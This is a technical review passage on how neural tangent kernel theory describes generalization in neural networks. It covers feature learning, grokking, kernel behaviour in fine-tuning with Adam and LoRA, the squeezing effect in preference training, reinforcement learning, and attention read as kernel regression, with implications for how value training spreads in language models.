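Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also tracked the kernel during training. It changed mainly along one direction, becoming better at expressing the function the network was learning. When they trained a network on the 500th eigenfunction of its starting kernel, the kernel's match with that function grew much more than its match with any of the other 999 eigenfunctions they examined.

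A two-layer linear network shows how this happens. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, analyze such a network in the common case where a single direction comes to dominate its hidden layer. Written for two inputs x and x′, their formula for the kernel is

K(x, x′) = c² x·x′ + f(x)f(x′)/c²

where f is the network's current output and c is the size of its last-layer weights. The first term is a fixed similarity between inputs, up to scale. The second grows as the network learns, and it makes two inputs more similar if the network already gives them outputs with the same sign.

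Suppose the inputs are an answer's honesty h and politeness p, and training leaves the network with f = h and c = 1. The kernel is then 2hh′ + pp′, which weights honesty twice as much as politeness. Suppose the developer then trains briefly on one more answer with h = p = 1, and the kernel hardly changes. If this raises the answer's score, two thirds of the increase comes from honesty and one third from politeness. Under the original kernel, each would have contributed half.

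This is one way earlier training could determine how a model generalizes from later examples. In Li and colleagues' cheese experiment, for example, the explanations could have given affordability or attachment to America more weight in the kernel.

The adapted kernel stays the same when f changes sign, so if the extra training step lowers the score of the honest, polite answer, two thirds of the decrease is attributed to honesty. In this small model, training that teaches a value also makes it easier to reverse.

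A kernel that fits the training labels better doesn't always generalize better. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on the 400th eigenfunction and then used its final kernel in a linear model. This model fitted the training labels much faster than one with the starting kernel, but its test accuracy was much lower. Most of the drop in test accuracy happened within a few passes through the data. On ordinary image categories, the final kernel greatly improved test accuracy for some networks. In *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks*, Göring, London and colleagues criticize existing theories for mostly measuring how much the features change rather than how useful the new features are.

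The training procedure affects the kernel too. Jiang and colleagues measured how well the kernel matches the labels with

yᵀKy / (‖y‖² ‖K‖)

where y is the list of labels and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. The measure equals 1 if each pair's similarity is proportional to the product of their labels. Across several architectures, including a small vision transformer, larger learning rates led to higher values by the end of training.

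The proposed explanation is that, with a large enough learning rate, the kernel's largest eigenvalue rises until gradient descent becomes unstable, then repeatedly falls and rises. In one fully connected network, the match rose by 0.029 over six steps as the loss surface became less curved, then fell by 0.021 over the next 15 as it became more curved. So two developers who used the same data and architecture but different learning rates could get models that measure similarity differently.

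Researchers have also built this kind of adaptation into kernel methods. The average gradient outer product is a table that records how strongly a predictor responds to changes in its inputs:

M = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇ₓf(xᵢ) ∇ₓf(xᵢ)ᵀ

The gradients here are with respect to the inputs, whereas the NTK uses gradients with respect to the parameters. In 2022, Radhakrishnan and colleagues used M to build recursive feature machines. Such a machine fits an ordinary kernel regression, computes M from the result, and changes the kernel to give more weight to differences along directions with large entries in M. It then repeats the process with the new kernel.

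For the three-detail parity rule, the correct M has a 1 on the diagonal for each relevant detail and zeros everywhere else. A kernel with this M would ignore the other 37 details, leaving only eight distinct situations to learn. However, M will give more weight to the right details only if the first regression picks up some trace of the rule. Each round uses a fixed kernel, but the labels influence the next round's kernel, so the limit of N/9,880 no longer applies.

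The two measures of adaptation can give different results. In Jiang and colleagues' two-layer linear network, large learning rates improved the NTK's match with the labels much more than M's match with the true rule.

### Feature learning at infinite width

A very wide network need not have a fixed kernel, as the small model of product units showed under a different scaling. Yang and Hu (2021), in *Tensor Programs IV*, prove this more generally for deep networks. Neither the standard scaling of weights and learning rates nor the one used in NTK theory has an infinite-width limit in which the network learns features, but a simple change to the standard scaling gives one that does. Yang and Hu derive formulas for this limit and test them on learning word vectors and on learning new tasks from a few examples.

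The formulas for the feature-learning limit are much harder to use than those for a fixed kernel. Microsoft's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning* explains that the limit depends on the whole course of training, so predicting how the network would treat an unfamiliar case requires following training step by step. The forum post on NTK models adds that Yang could run experiments only on networks with very few layers or with linear units.

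How a transformer behaves as it grows depends on which of its dimensions is increased. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan, 2024) first considers increasing the size of each attention head while keeping the number of heads fixed. It shows that stable training by gradient descent then requires dividing the attention scores by the head's dimension N instead of the usual √N. Otherwise the gradients grow without limit after two or more steps. With this scaling, the heads all learn the same attention pattern as N grows, so having many heads gives no advantage over having one. In vision transformers trained for 2,500 steps, the variance between heads shrank in proportion to 1/N².

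Adding heads while keeping their size fixed avoids this. Different heads then keep different attention patterns throughout training, and the model's outputs and the similarities between its internal representations stop depending on the random starting weights. That dependence remained in the layers with few heads that Sakai and colleagues studied.

In Bordelon and colleagues' limit, the learned similarities still depend on which examples the model sees at each step. Training on the same value data in a different order could therefore change how the model generalizes, which can't happen with a fixed-kernel learner trained until it fits all its data. Their analysis keeps the number of training steps fixed as the model grows, but developers usually train larger models for longer.

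### Grokking

Some networks fit their training data perfectly long before they do well on new cases. Researchers call this grokking. A standard example is modular addition, in which the network must add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. Accuracy on the training pairs reaches 100% while accuracy on other pairs is still very low. Much later, accuracy on those other pairs rises quickly.

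Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023 that such a network first trains lazily, fitting the training labels with its initial features, and later changes its features and finds a solution that works for new cases. On this account, the delay between the two stages depends on how strongly the network's output scaling favours lazy training and on how poorly the initial NTK matches the labels.

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) refine this account in *Two Speeds of Learning* by separating a network's last layer from the earlier layers, which produce the features. They measure how easily a linear classifier could separate the classes using those features, and compare the network's own last layer with the best one they can fit. They apply this to modular addition, combining permutations and the parity of three out of 40 inputs, training transformers as well as simpler networks where possible.

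In these experiments, the features improve slowly from early in training, not suddenly at the end. The last layer learns faster and fits the training cases before the features are good enough for new ones. The jump in test accuracy can therefore happen without a sudden change of regime. A previously reported case of grokking on handwritten digits had a different cause. An unusual training setup made the features worse at first, so the later improvement was partly a recovery.

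A perfect score on training judgments is therefore weak evidence about which rule a model has learned. The model may have memorized the judgments using features that don't suit new cases, or it may have found a rule that extends to them. Longer training moved models from memorization to a general rule on these small tasks, which have exact answers. It's much less clear that this would happen with human judgments, which are noisy and sometimes inconsistent.

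### Reading features from the empirical NTK

If training shapes the kernel around what a network learns, the kernel of a trained network should contain information about its features. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) tests this on networks where researchers already know how the computation works.

The first is a small network trained on modular addition with p = 29. It represents each input a as waves, cos(2πka/29) and sin(2πka/29) for k from 1 to 14, and combines these into waves that depend on the sum a + b. Lin computed the eigenvectors of the trained network's kernel and found two groups of 56 with distinctly larger eigenvalues than the rest. The first group matched the waves for the separate inputs with a score of 27.54 out of 28, compared with about 1.8 for random directions. The second group matched the waves for the sum with a score of 26.53.

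The first group was present before training because it follows from the architecture and the way the data encode numbers. The second group matched the sum waves poorly at the start, but the match improved smoothly during training, fastest around the beginning of grokking. This kernel-based measure therefore supports Chou and colleagues' finding that features develop gradually.

A one-layer transformer trained on the same task used only a few wave frequencies, which depended on its random initialization. The top eigenvectors of its kernel, computed separately for different sets of parameters, matched the waves at those frequencies almost perfectly. Two copies with different initializations can therefore answer correctly using different measures of similarity.

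Lin then applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google, using 1,024 passages from a collection of simple stories. She tested how well the kernel's top eigenvectors indicated grammatical properties of the model's predicted next word, such as whether it was a noun or in the past tense. They did better than the main directions of variation in the model's activations on 13 of 14 properties. For plural words, for example, the kernel eigenvector ranked a random plural case above a random non-plural case 80% of the time, compared with 72% for the activation direction.

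A trained language model's kernel has directions that correspond to recognizable concepts, which partly addresses the complaint in *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* that wave-like eigenfunctions have no clear connection to concepts such as deception. However, grammar is much easier to label than deception, and Lin doesn't test whether changing one of these directions would change the model's behaviour.

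### Data needed and algorithms learned

A rule that is hard to learn can still be easy to compute. In the parity example, a learner that knows which three details matter needs only two multiplications to get the answer. Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Algorithmic Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, argue that feature learning reduces the number of examples needed but doesn't extend the range of algorithms that a very wide transformer can learn to run.

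Under one definition, a transformer captures an algorithm if it learns it on inputs up to some length and the number of extra examples it then needs for longer inputs grows no faster than the logarithm of their length. This excludes models that learn each length from scratch.

They derive a limit on computation from the kernel formula. In the lazy regime, an infinitely wide transformer's prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to its training examples. A computer can estimate each similarity in about T³ operations, and the number of examples hardly grows with T. So a computer can approximate any algorithm the transformer captures, on most inputs, in only slightly more than T³ operations. The transformer therefore can't capture an algorithm for a task that needs more operations than that.

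Feature learning changes the similarities, but computing them takes no more operations, so the same limit applies. Davidovich and Ringel also derive a tighter limit of about T² for both regimes. This assumes that a finite transformer approaches its infinite-width limit at a rate that doesn't depend on T, and they give a partial argument for that assumption. A verdict that required checking every group of four people mentioned in a text would take about T⁴ operations, which exceeds both limits with or without feature learning.

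In experiments, transformers captured sorting and the task of finding an earlier copy of a word and repeating what followed it. They failed to capture two graph problems. Finding the smallest set of links whose removal separates two points takes about T³ operations, which exceeds the tighter limit. Finding the shortest path between two points takes only about T log T operations on the graphs tested, which is within the limits, yet transformers with 4 layers and with 40 layers both failed. The bias toward simple algorithms must therefore be stronger than the theory explains.

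The limits apply only to models that answer in a single step, because writing out reasoning first, as many current language models do, adds computation with each written step.

### The dispute over whether NTK models can learn features

The forum post on NTK models argues that these models leave out what makes deep learning work. In the NTK limit, each internal unit changes by a vanishing amount during training. A unit that detects cars would therefore have to exist at random initialization, which is very unlikely. The post concludes that these models also can't explain transfer learning, in which training on one task helps a network learn another from little data.

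One commenter objects that a feature need not be a single unit. Suppose each of N units changes by 1/√N. When N is large, no single unit changes noticeably, but a weighted sum of the units changes by 1 if each weight has size 1/√N and the same sign as that unit's change. Interpretability researchers often look for features in such combinations. The commenter also points out that training on the first task changes the network's output, so the network starts the second task from a different point, which can affect what it learns.

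The post's writer accepts both points in part. Some combinations do change, though probably very few, and the kernel still stays the same. The writer also withdraws the claim that NTK models can't do transfer learning, and says instead that they do the minimum possible. They carry over only the starting output, so a feature helps only if it has the same relation to the labels in both tasks. If the second task reverses the labels, the starting output becomes harmful, but an adapted kernel still emphasizes the right feature.

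A different reply, in the discussion of *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, is that a good account of generalization need not mention features. A Bayesian learner can be described without them, as starting with a prior over functions and updating it on the data. A prior that generalized exactly as neural networks do would be useful even if it left out how their internal units change. The answer in the thread is that any such prior would have to account for feature learning implicitly, because features that develop during training help networks generalize well.

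In the parity example, a Bayesian learner that gives all 9,880 candidate rules equal prior probability will almost always identify the right one after 24 error-free examples. Its prior is fixed and it has no features to change. But this prior is not a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process with the same covariances predicts by kernel regression and needs thousands of examples. So an account of generalization can leave out feature learning, but it can't explain results like this one by regression with a fixed kernel.

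Nobody has written down such a prior for a real transformer. Even the participant who defends the approach concedes that the NTK model leaves out how a network's learning depends on its earlier training, which makes it hard to apply directly to fine-tuning.

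## Whether fine-tuning a pretrained transformer behaves like kernel regression

Developers set much of a language model's character after pretraining. By then the model already has features for language, people and situations, and its weights need to move much less than they did from their random start. Kernel regression may therefore describe fine-tuning even if it doesn't describe pretraining. If it does, a developer could work out before fine-tuning where new behaviour would spread and where the model would keep its pretrained behaviour.

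### Two conditions for kernel behaviour

Malladi and colleagues call their two conditions for kernel behaviour linearization and fixed features. Linearization applies to each training step:

f(x; θₜ) − f(x; θₜ₋₁) ≈ ∇f(x; θₜ₋₁) · (θₜ − θₜ₋₁)

Fixed features means ∇f(x; θₜ) ≈ ∇f(x; θ₀) throughout training. Linearization alone allows the gradients to change slightly at every step, so the kernel could change completely over many steps. If both conditions hold, the empirical NTK of the pretrained model describes every step.

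Whether a transformer meets these conditions depends partly on the prompt. The model in the experiments fills in missing words, so to classify a film review, Malladi and colleagues follow it with "It was" and a blank, then compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. Pretraining included many similar sentences, so the model does fairly well before any fine-tuning. They call a task natural if the error on every example vanishes as the pretrained network gets wider, and they prove that fine-tuning on a natural task meets both conditions in that limit.

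The proof relies on ordinary gradient descent moving the weights in proportion to the remaining error. Halving the error halves the weight change and the linear part of the change in output, but it cuts the effects of curvature to a quarter, because they grow with the square of the weight change. Without a prompt, the developer has to attach a new output layer, whose initial errors don't vanish however wide the pretrained network is.

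There is little direct evidence that errors vanish with width. Malladi and colleagues compared versions of the model that were 768 and 1,024 units wide on nine tasks. The wider version had a smaller average error on four tasks, the same error on two and a larger error on three. The wider version also has more layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

On this account, value training should most resemble kernel regression when it teaches behavior the pretrained model can already produce from a natural prompt. Training on an unfamiliar format or an invented code of conduct would require larger changes to the model.

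### A kernel for Adam

Developers usually train transformers with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Early in training, with a small learning rate, this comes close to moving every weight by the same amount, with only the sign of the gradient determining the direction. Malladi and colleagues derive the corresponding kernel, in which x′ is the training example:

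K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′))

The sign kernel isn't symmetric. Suppose a model has two weights, with gradients (3, 0.1) at x and (0.1, 1) at x′. The ordinary NTK gives the pair a similarity of 0.4 in both directions. Under the sign kernel, a step on x′ moves the output at x by 3.1 units but the output at x′ itself by only 1.1. So training on one kind of situation could change behaviour more in another kind than in the one trained on, and two developers who used the same value data with different optimizers could get models that generalize differently.

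Steps based only on signs are also the same size whether the error is large or small, so small errors no longer guarantee small weight changes. The theorem for Adam therefore assumes that the fine-tuning learning rate shrinks along with the pretrained model's error.

### Results on fourteen tasks

The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model now mainly of historical interest. The main tests used 16 or 64 training examples per label and five random samples of the data for each task. Kernel regression reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance on 12 of 14 tasks, and on eight of those, fine-tuning consistently met both conditions for kernel behaviour. On five tasks, fine-tuning consistently failed to show kernel behaviour. The table gives accuracy with 64 examples per label for three tasks that showed kernel behaviour and the five that did not.

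| Task | Kernel regression | Fine-tuning | Kernel behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 89.2% | 89.7% | Yes |
| Film-review sentiment (MR) | 86.4% | 85.6% | Yes |
| Customer-review sentiment (CR) | 93.7% | 94.3% | Yes |
| Opinion in short phrases (MPQA) | 81.2% | 84.8% | No |
| Type of question (TREC) | 77.8% | 93.2% | No |
| Whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) | 67.3% | 72.8% | No |
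| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 60.4% | 68.7% | No |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 65.5% | 77.3% | No |

Malladi and colleagues attribute these failures to the prompts. The prompt for classifying question types was just a colon, and those for MNLI and SNLI put "Maybe" between two sentences, which was often ungrammatical. Removing the prompt also hurt kernel regression on a task where it had succeeded. On SST-2 with 16 examples per label, its accuracy fell from 88.3% to 62.3% without the prompt, while fine-tuning's fell only from 89.0% to 79.7%.

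However, awkward prompts don't fully explain the kernel's failures. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 48% on MNLI and 50% on SNLI, well above the one in three expected by chance, yet the kernel did poorly on both. On RTE, a similar task with two labels, the model started at 53%, close to chance, and the kernel nearly matched fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues don't explain this difference. The failures are relevant to value learning because deciding whether a rule covers a case is more like checking whether one sentence follows from another than like judging the tone of a review.

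The researchers also linearized the model around its pretrained weights and compared it with the fine-tuned model. With Adam and 64 examples per label, the linearized model achieved 93% of fine-tuning's accuracy gain on SST-2, but only 35% on MNLI and 26% on SNLI. The researchers set lenient thresholds by hand. They counted linearization as holding if the linearized model achieved at least half of fine-tuning's improvement, and features as fixed if the kernel's entries changed on average by less than twice their original size. Even on SST-2, the entries changed by an average of 66% with 64 examples per label.

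### Learning rates, longer training and late-stage Adam

A large learning rate can take fine-tuning out of the kernel regime even on a task that kernel regression handles well. When classifying news articles by topic, kernel regression came within about a point of fine-tuning with Adam, but the fine-tuning run did not behave linearly. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would also have solved the task, but they selected a larger one when searching for the best accuracy. A developer who tunes the learning rate for performance may therefore leave the kernel regime without needing to.

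More data can have the same effect. On one paraphrase task, fine-tuning scored 0.5 points higher than kernel regression with 16 examples per label, 3.6 higher with 64 and 8.5 higher with 512. On classifying question types, however, the gap shrank from 24 points to 9 over the same range. But runs with more examples also had more training steps, so the features had more time to change.

Adam causes a further problem in long runs because its running averages include earlier gradients, so an example's effect depends on what came before it. With large batches, the effect also depends on the other examples in the batch, while a kernel compares only two cases at a time. Suppose three examples have gradients of 1, 1 and −3 for some weight. Their sum is −1, so a sign update on the batch moves the weight in the direction the third example requires, whereas three separate sign updates would add up to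 a step in the opposite direction. Littwin and Yang found in 2023 that no kernel can describe Adam training in general when batches are large.

### Keeping the model near its pretrained weights

A developer who wants predictable fine-tuning can try to keep it in the linear regime. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) adds the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training loss, where θ is the model's weights and θ₀ is their pretrained values. In a linear model, this amounts to the ridge penalty in kernel ridge regression.

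A ridge penalty weakens the trained behaviour but doesn't confine it to the training cases. In the earlier example with 100 distinct situations and a shared similarity of 0.05, suppose the penalty adds 1 to every diagonal entry of K. The shift on the training cases falls from 100% to 86% of its target. The shift in an unrelated situation falls from 84% to 72%, which is still 84% of the shift on the training cases.

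Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove two bounds for networks trained on squared error. The first limits how far the weights move. It grows in proportion to training time without the penalty and levels off with the penalty. The second limits the gap between the network's output and that of its linearized version. This bound is larger if the pretrained model's errors are large or if the network's gradients change quickly as the weights move. It keeps growing with training time even under a strong penalty, so it doesn't guarantee that the network stays close to linear over a long run. Part of this growth arises because the derivation applies the penalty to the network but not to the linear model, so the bound would grow even if the network were exactly linear.

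The experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an efficient method that keeps each pretrained weight matrix fixed and trains a small correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, one initialized randomly and the other at zero. Malladi and colleagues had already proved that, within the kernel regime, LoRA gives nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning if the thin matrices are wide enough. This is because the gradients of LoRA's trainable weights start as random projections of the full gradients, and these projections roughly preserve the inner products that define the kernel.

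Rahimi Afzal and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base with LoRA, applying the penalty only where pulling the weights back would not raise the training loss. The table gives their results on SST-2. The output gap is the difference between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and its linearized version.

| Penalty λ | Distance moved by the weights | Output gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
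| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that stronger penalties make fine-tuning more linear. The strongest penalties do, but weak penalties widened the gap on this task, even though they kept the weights much closer to their starting values. Staying close to the pretrained weights is therefore not enough to show that a model stayed in the kernel regime. On their other task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, every penalty reduced the gap somewhat.

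To test whether the kernel can predict how well fine-tuning will go, they also computed its condition number from only 32 training examples. This is the ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, after adding a small constant to both. Datasets with higher condition numbers tended to have lower accuracy, but the condition number was little help in predicting accuracy within a dataset. On restaurant and business reviews, it ranged from 39 to 4,167 depending on which weights LoRA trained, while accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%. The theory also doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning, because it applies only when the developer explicitly adds the penalty.

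### Kernel drift in larger models

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, measured how the kernel changed while LoRA tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to recognize sentiment in financial text. The cosine similarity between the current and starting kernels, which equals 1 if one is a multiple of the other, stayed above 0.99. The kernel's overall size changed, but this mainly affects the speed of learning and doesn't alter the direction of learning.

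A kernel can change in ways that matter and still have a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the original. Wang and colleagues' theorem allows an error in each update of up to about 14%, relative to the size of the starting kernel. Cosine similarity also gives most weight to what all the cases share. Suppose half of a set of prompts are dangerous and half are harmless, and two prompts have similarity 1.1 if they are of the same kind and 0.9 if they are not. If training changed every similarity to 1, the kernel would no longer separate the two kinds, but its cosine similarity to the original would be 0.995. For value training, it would be more useful to measure drift along the distinctions that the training is meant to teach.

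Wang and colleagues also compared kernel regression with fine-tuning on 1,000 examples per task. Kernel regression scored 71.6% on financial tasks, 54.5% on legal ones and 88.4% on a psychological one, while fine-tuning scored 77.3%, 52.4% and 85.1%. They count this as a success because the kernel reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's accuracy each time. But the pretrained model also reaches that threshold with no further training, scoring 72.5%, 58.9% and 78.8%, so these results don't show that the kernel accounts for what fine-tuning changed.

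Better evidence comes from using the kernel to choose training data. For each specialist task, Wang and colleagues started with 1,000 examples and added 9,000 from a general collection of 1.8 million. They first narrowed the collection by comparing embeddings, then picked the examples with the highest average kernel similarity to the specialist ones. After training on the combined data, Llama's average accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 74.3% for a random choice and 74.9% for a choice by embeddings alone. For Qwen, the figures were 78.6%, 72.9% and 75.3%. So the starting kernel contains some information about how training on one example affects another task. Selection took about 31 hours on one GPU. A developer could use the same method to look for general training data that would interact strongly with a set of value examples.

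### How one update changes other answers

Even if the kernel drifts over a long run, the current kernel describes what each small step does. Ren and Sutherland used this in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025) to analyze how training on one answer changes the probabilities of others. Let π(· | x) be the model's list of probabilities for every possible next token after the text x. If the model takes a small step toward the token y after a training text x′, the probabilities after another text x change by

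Δ log π(· | x) ≈ η T K(x, x′) d

where η is the learning rate.

The vector d is 1 for y and 0 for every other token, minus the model's current probabilities π(· | x′), and it gives the direction of the update at x′. The kernel K(x, x′), here a matrix with a row and a column for every token, converts that update into a change at x. T then subtracts the average change, weighted by the probabilities at x, so that the probabilities still sum to one.

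Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, splits the kernel into two parts, following earlier work with Sato. Let φ(x) be the feature vector passed to the last layer and W the matrix that turns it into a score for each token. The representation part is φ(x) · φ(x′) multiplied by the identity matrix. Through this part, training that raises or lowers a token's score in one context also changes the same token's score in other contexts, by an amount that depends on how similar the features are. The gradient part describes how a training step changes the features themselves. Because it involves W, it can also change the scores of different tokens.

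The representation part distinguishes only weakly between prompts. Tomihari measured the cosine similarity between feature vectors from different samples. It averaged 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B, with a minimum of 0.25, and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. If all feature vectors had the same length and this part were the whole kernel, a single training case in Pythia would pass on about 60% of its shift to a typical unrelated prompt, compared with 5% in the earlier example. Tomihari proves that whenever these similarities are positive, the representation part raises the trained token most, whatever the other text is about. Training a model to begin some answers with a refusal would therefore also make refusals more likely after harmless requests, unless the gradient part or other examples counteracted this.

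### Pushing down unlikely answers

Preference training lowers the probability of some answers, which can have unintended effects on the others. To lower an answer's probability, the training step reverses the sign of d. That answer's score falls, and every other answer's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable of the others gains the most. Suppose a model has four possible answers to a question, each a single token, and training takes one large step against either the insulting answer or the evasive one.

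| Answer | Before | After a step against the insulting answer | After a step against the evasive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 60% | 68.3% | 43.9% |
| Flattering | 30% | 25.3% | 44.2% |
| Honest | 9% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Insulting | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down the insulting answer, which had a probability below 1%, raised the probability of the evasive answer by more than eight percentage points and mostly lowered those of the flattering and honest answers. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Pushing down the evasive answer, which was already common, made all the others more likely. The kernel carries both effects over to similar prompts.

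Ren and Sutherland found the squeezing effect in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected one's. If both answers are single tokens after the same prompt, the side effects on the scores of other answers cancel exactly. In longer answers they don't, because once the two answers diverge, the model predicts their tokens from different preceding text.

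The risk is greatest when the rejected answers come from another source and the model would rarely write them itself. Rejected answers that the model has just generated are usually fairly likely, so making them less likely spreads probability more widely. Training a model against rare, shocking answers could therefore strengthen its most common habit, even an undesirable one.

### Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers

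Tomihari extends the decomposition to reinforcement learning. The model generates an answer, and training multiplies the step toward each token in the answer by the answer's reward. The reward includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model's output probabilities. Unlike the penalty of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues, this one doesn't directly limit how far the weights or gradients move.

This kind of training tends to make models more confident and their answers less varied. Tomihari attributes this to the representation part of the kernel, because a positive reward raises the probability of whatever tokens the model sampled, and it mostly samples tokens that were already likely. This explanation is incomplete, because if every answer received the same reward, the expected update would be zero, since rare answers produce larger updates when they appear. A systematic increase in confidence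 also requires something else, such as higher rewards for answers that were already likely, or chance variation from training on a few samples at a time.

The experiments show the increase. Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO, a method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. The model's uncertainty about its first token fell throughout training, and its answers became more alike in meaning and style. The trained model earned more reward than the starting model, but the gap narrowed when both could generate several answers and keep the best. So some of the improvement came from concentrating probability on good answers that the starting model could already produce.

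Changes to the kernel also seem to affect how this training proceeds. In one experiment, Tomihari first trained only the last layer, W, and then the whole model. The first stage barely raised the reward, but the model then improved faster than one trained normally. Since W appears in the gradient part of the kernel, the first stage may have helped mainly by changing the kernel, although the last layer's new starting point could also have contributed.

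Reinforcement learning would differ from ordinary kernel regression even if the kernel stayed fixed. Regression fits a fixed set of examples with target labels, but in reinforcement learning the model's current behaviour determines which examples it trains on. Suppose the pretrained model answers a type of question honestly 1% of the time, and training samples eight answers per question. About 92% of the questions will then have no honest answer to reward. Supervised fine-tuning on honest answers would instead push the model strongly toward them from the first step, because its error on them is large.

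Chance can also have lasting effects. Two runs that sample different answers early on will reinforce different behaviour, and each will then generate more training data reflecting the behaviour it reinforced. The kernel can describe how each training step changes the model's answers to other prompts, but the starting model and the list of prompts don't determine which behaviour a run ends up with.

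## In-context learning as kernel regression

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the tangent kernel doesn't describe how the model uses the examples in the prompt. The model can only compare parts of the text with each other, which it does through attention.

### Attention as a kernel smoother

With a query q at the current position, and keys kᵢ and values vᵢ at the positions it can see, an attention head outputs

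Σᵢ vᵢ exp(q · kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ/√d)

where d is the number of coordinates in a key. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, pointed out that this is a kernel smoother. The kernel is exp(q · k/√d), and the value vectors take the place of the labels. The network learns both the similarity and what it averages, which can be labels but also grammatical information or anything else that the tokens' vectors contain.

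Expanding the inner product shows how this kernel relates to the Gaussian one:

exp(q · k/√d) = exp(−‖q − k‖²/2√d) × exp(‖q‖²/2√d) × exp(‖k‖²/2√d)

The factor with ‖q‖ is the same for every key, so it cancels when the head divides by the total. If all keys have the same length, the last factor cancels too, and the head is a Gaussian smoother. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) derives this for vectors of length 1 and finds a bandwidth of d^¼. With d = 64 the bandwidth is 2.8, but two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the largest weight is at most 1.28 times the smallest. Longer queries and keys let a network be more selective. If the keys differ in length, an example with a longer key gets extra weight whatever the query is.

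The query and key matrices usually differ, so token *a* can be more similar to token *b* than *b* is to *a*. *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) proves that attention can learn kernels that are neither symmetric nor positive definite. A smoother still works with these kernels because its weights are positive, but Gaussian process theory, including its posterior variance, doesn't apply. In Tsai and colleagues' experiments, symmetric kernels did about as well, so the asymmetry may not matter much in practice.

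Like any smoother, a single head ignores how similar the examples are to one another. As *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) explains, Gaussian-process regression inverts the matrix of similarities among the examples, and attention replaces this step with a softmax, which takes less computation. Suppose a prompt contains nine near-copies of an approved case (+1) and one disapproved case (−1), all equally similar to a new case. The smoother predicts (9 − 1)/10 = +0.8, while ridgeless regression treats the nine copies as one case and predicts about 0. A transformer with many layers could correct for repetition, because earlier layers can compare the examples with one another.

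Santos and colleagues show that some alternatives to softmax correspond to kernels that fall to exactly zero beyond a certain distance. In one of them, the weights are undefined (0/0) when no key is within that distance. The others avoid this by adjusting the range so that it always includes at least one key. Since the weights then sum to one, the head has no built-in way to return to a prior when nothing in the prompt is relevant, though it could approximate this by attending to tokens that carry no label.

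### Label averaging in GPT-J

Han and colleagues were the first to explain in-context learning in language models as smoothing over the examples in the prompt. They assume that pretraining text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes from token to token and sets the probability of each token. Each task corresponds to a different starting state. They prove that as the number of examples n grows, the gap between the smoother's prediction and the ideal Bayesian prediction shrinks roughly as 1/√n, down to a constant. This constant depends on how much the task's text differs from pretraining text in general.

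The proof shows that both predictions approach the correct answer for the task. Any method that eventually learns the task would do the same, so the theorem shows that smoothing can work but not that transformers use it. The theorem's kernel is also an inner product, whereas softmax attention uses the exponential of one. Han and colleagues call the match with attention a loose analogy.

The experiments used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 448 attention heads. When the model classified film reviews after seeing labelled examples, many heads attended strongly to the label tokens. Han and colleagues then calculated an average of the labels for each head, weighted by the head's attention to the examples. For one head in the middle layers, the result matched the model's answer 89.2% of the time. On five other tasks, the best head for each task matched 63% to 84% of the answers. Choosing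 the best of 448 heads makes these figures higher than they would be for a head chosen in advance, and a match doesn't prove that the head causes the answer.

These attention heads gave somewhat more weight to an example when the model's next-word predictions after reading it alone were similar to its predictions after the new case. On film reviews, kernel regression with the best head's features was 78.9% accurate, close to the model's 80.5%. With features from two standard sentence encoders, which measure general similarity, it was 50.3% and 52.3% accurate, about chance. If the same holds for moral judgments, the model would treat two cases as similar when it expects similar text to follow them, even if people would not judge them alike.

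Han and colleagues acknowledge that two known facts about in-context learning don't fit the kernel-regression account. Models' answers depend on the order of the examples, but kernel regression gives the same answer for any order. Models also often do fairly well when the examples have random labels, although averaging random labels should give random answers.

### Attention scores and the Gaussian kernel

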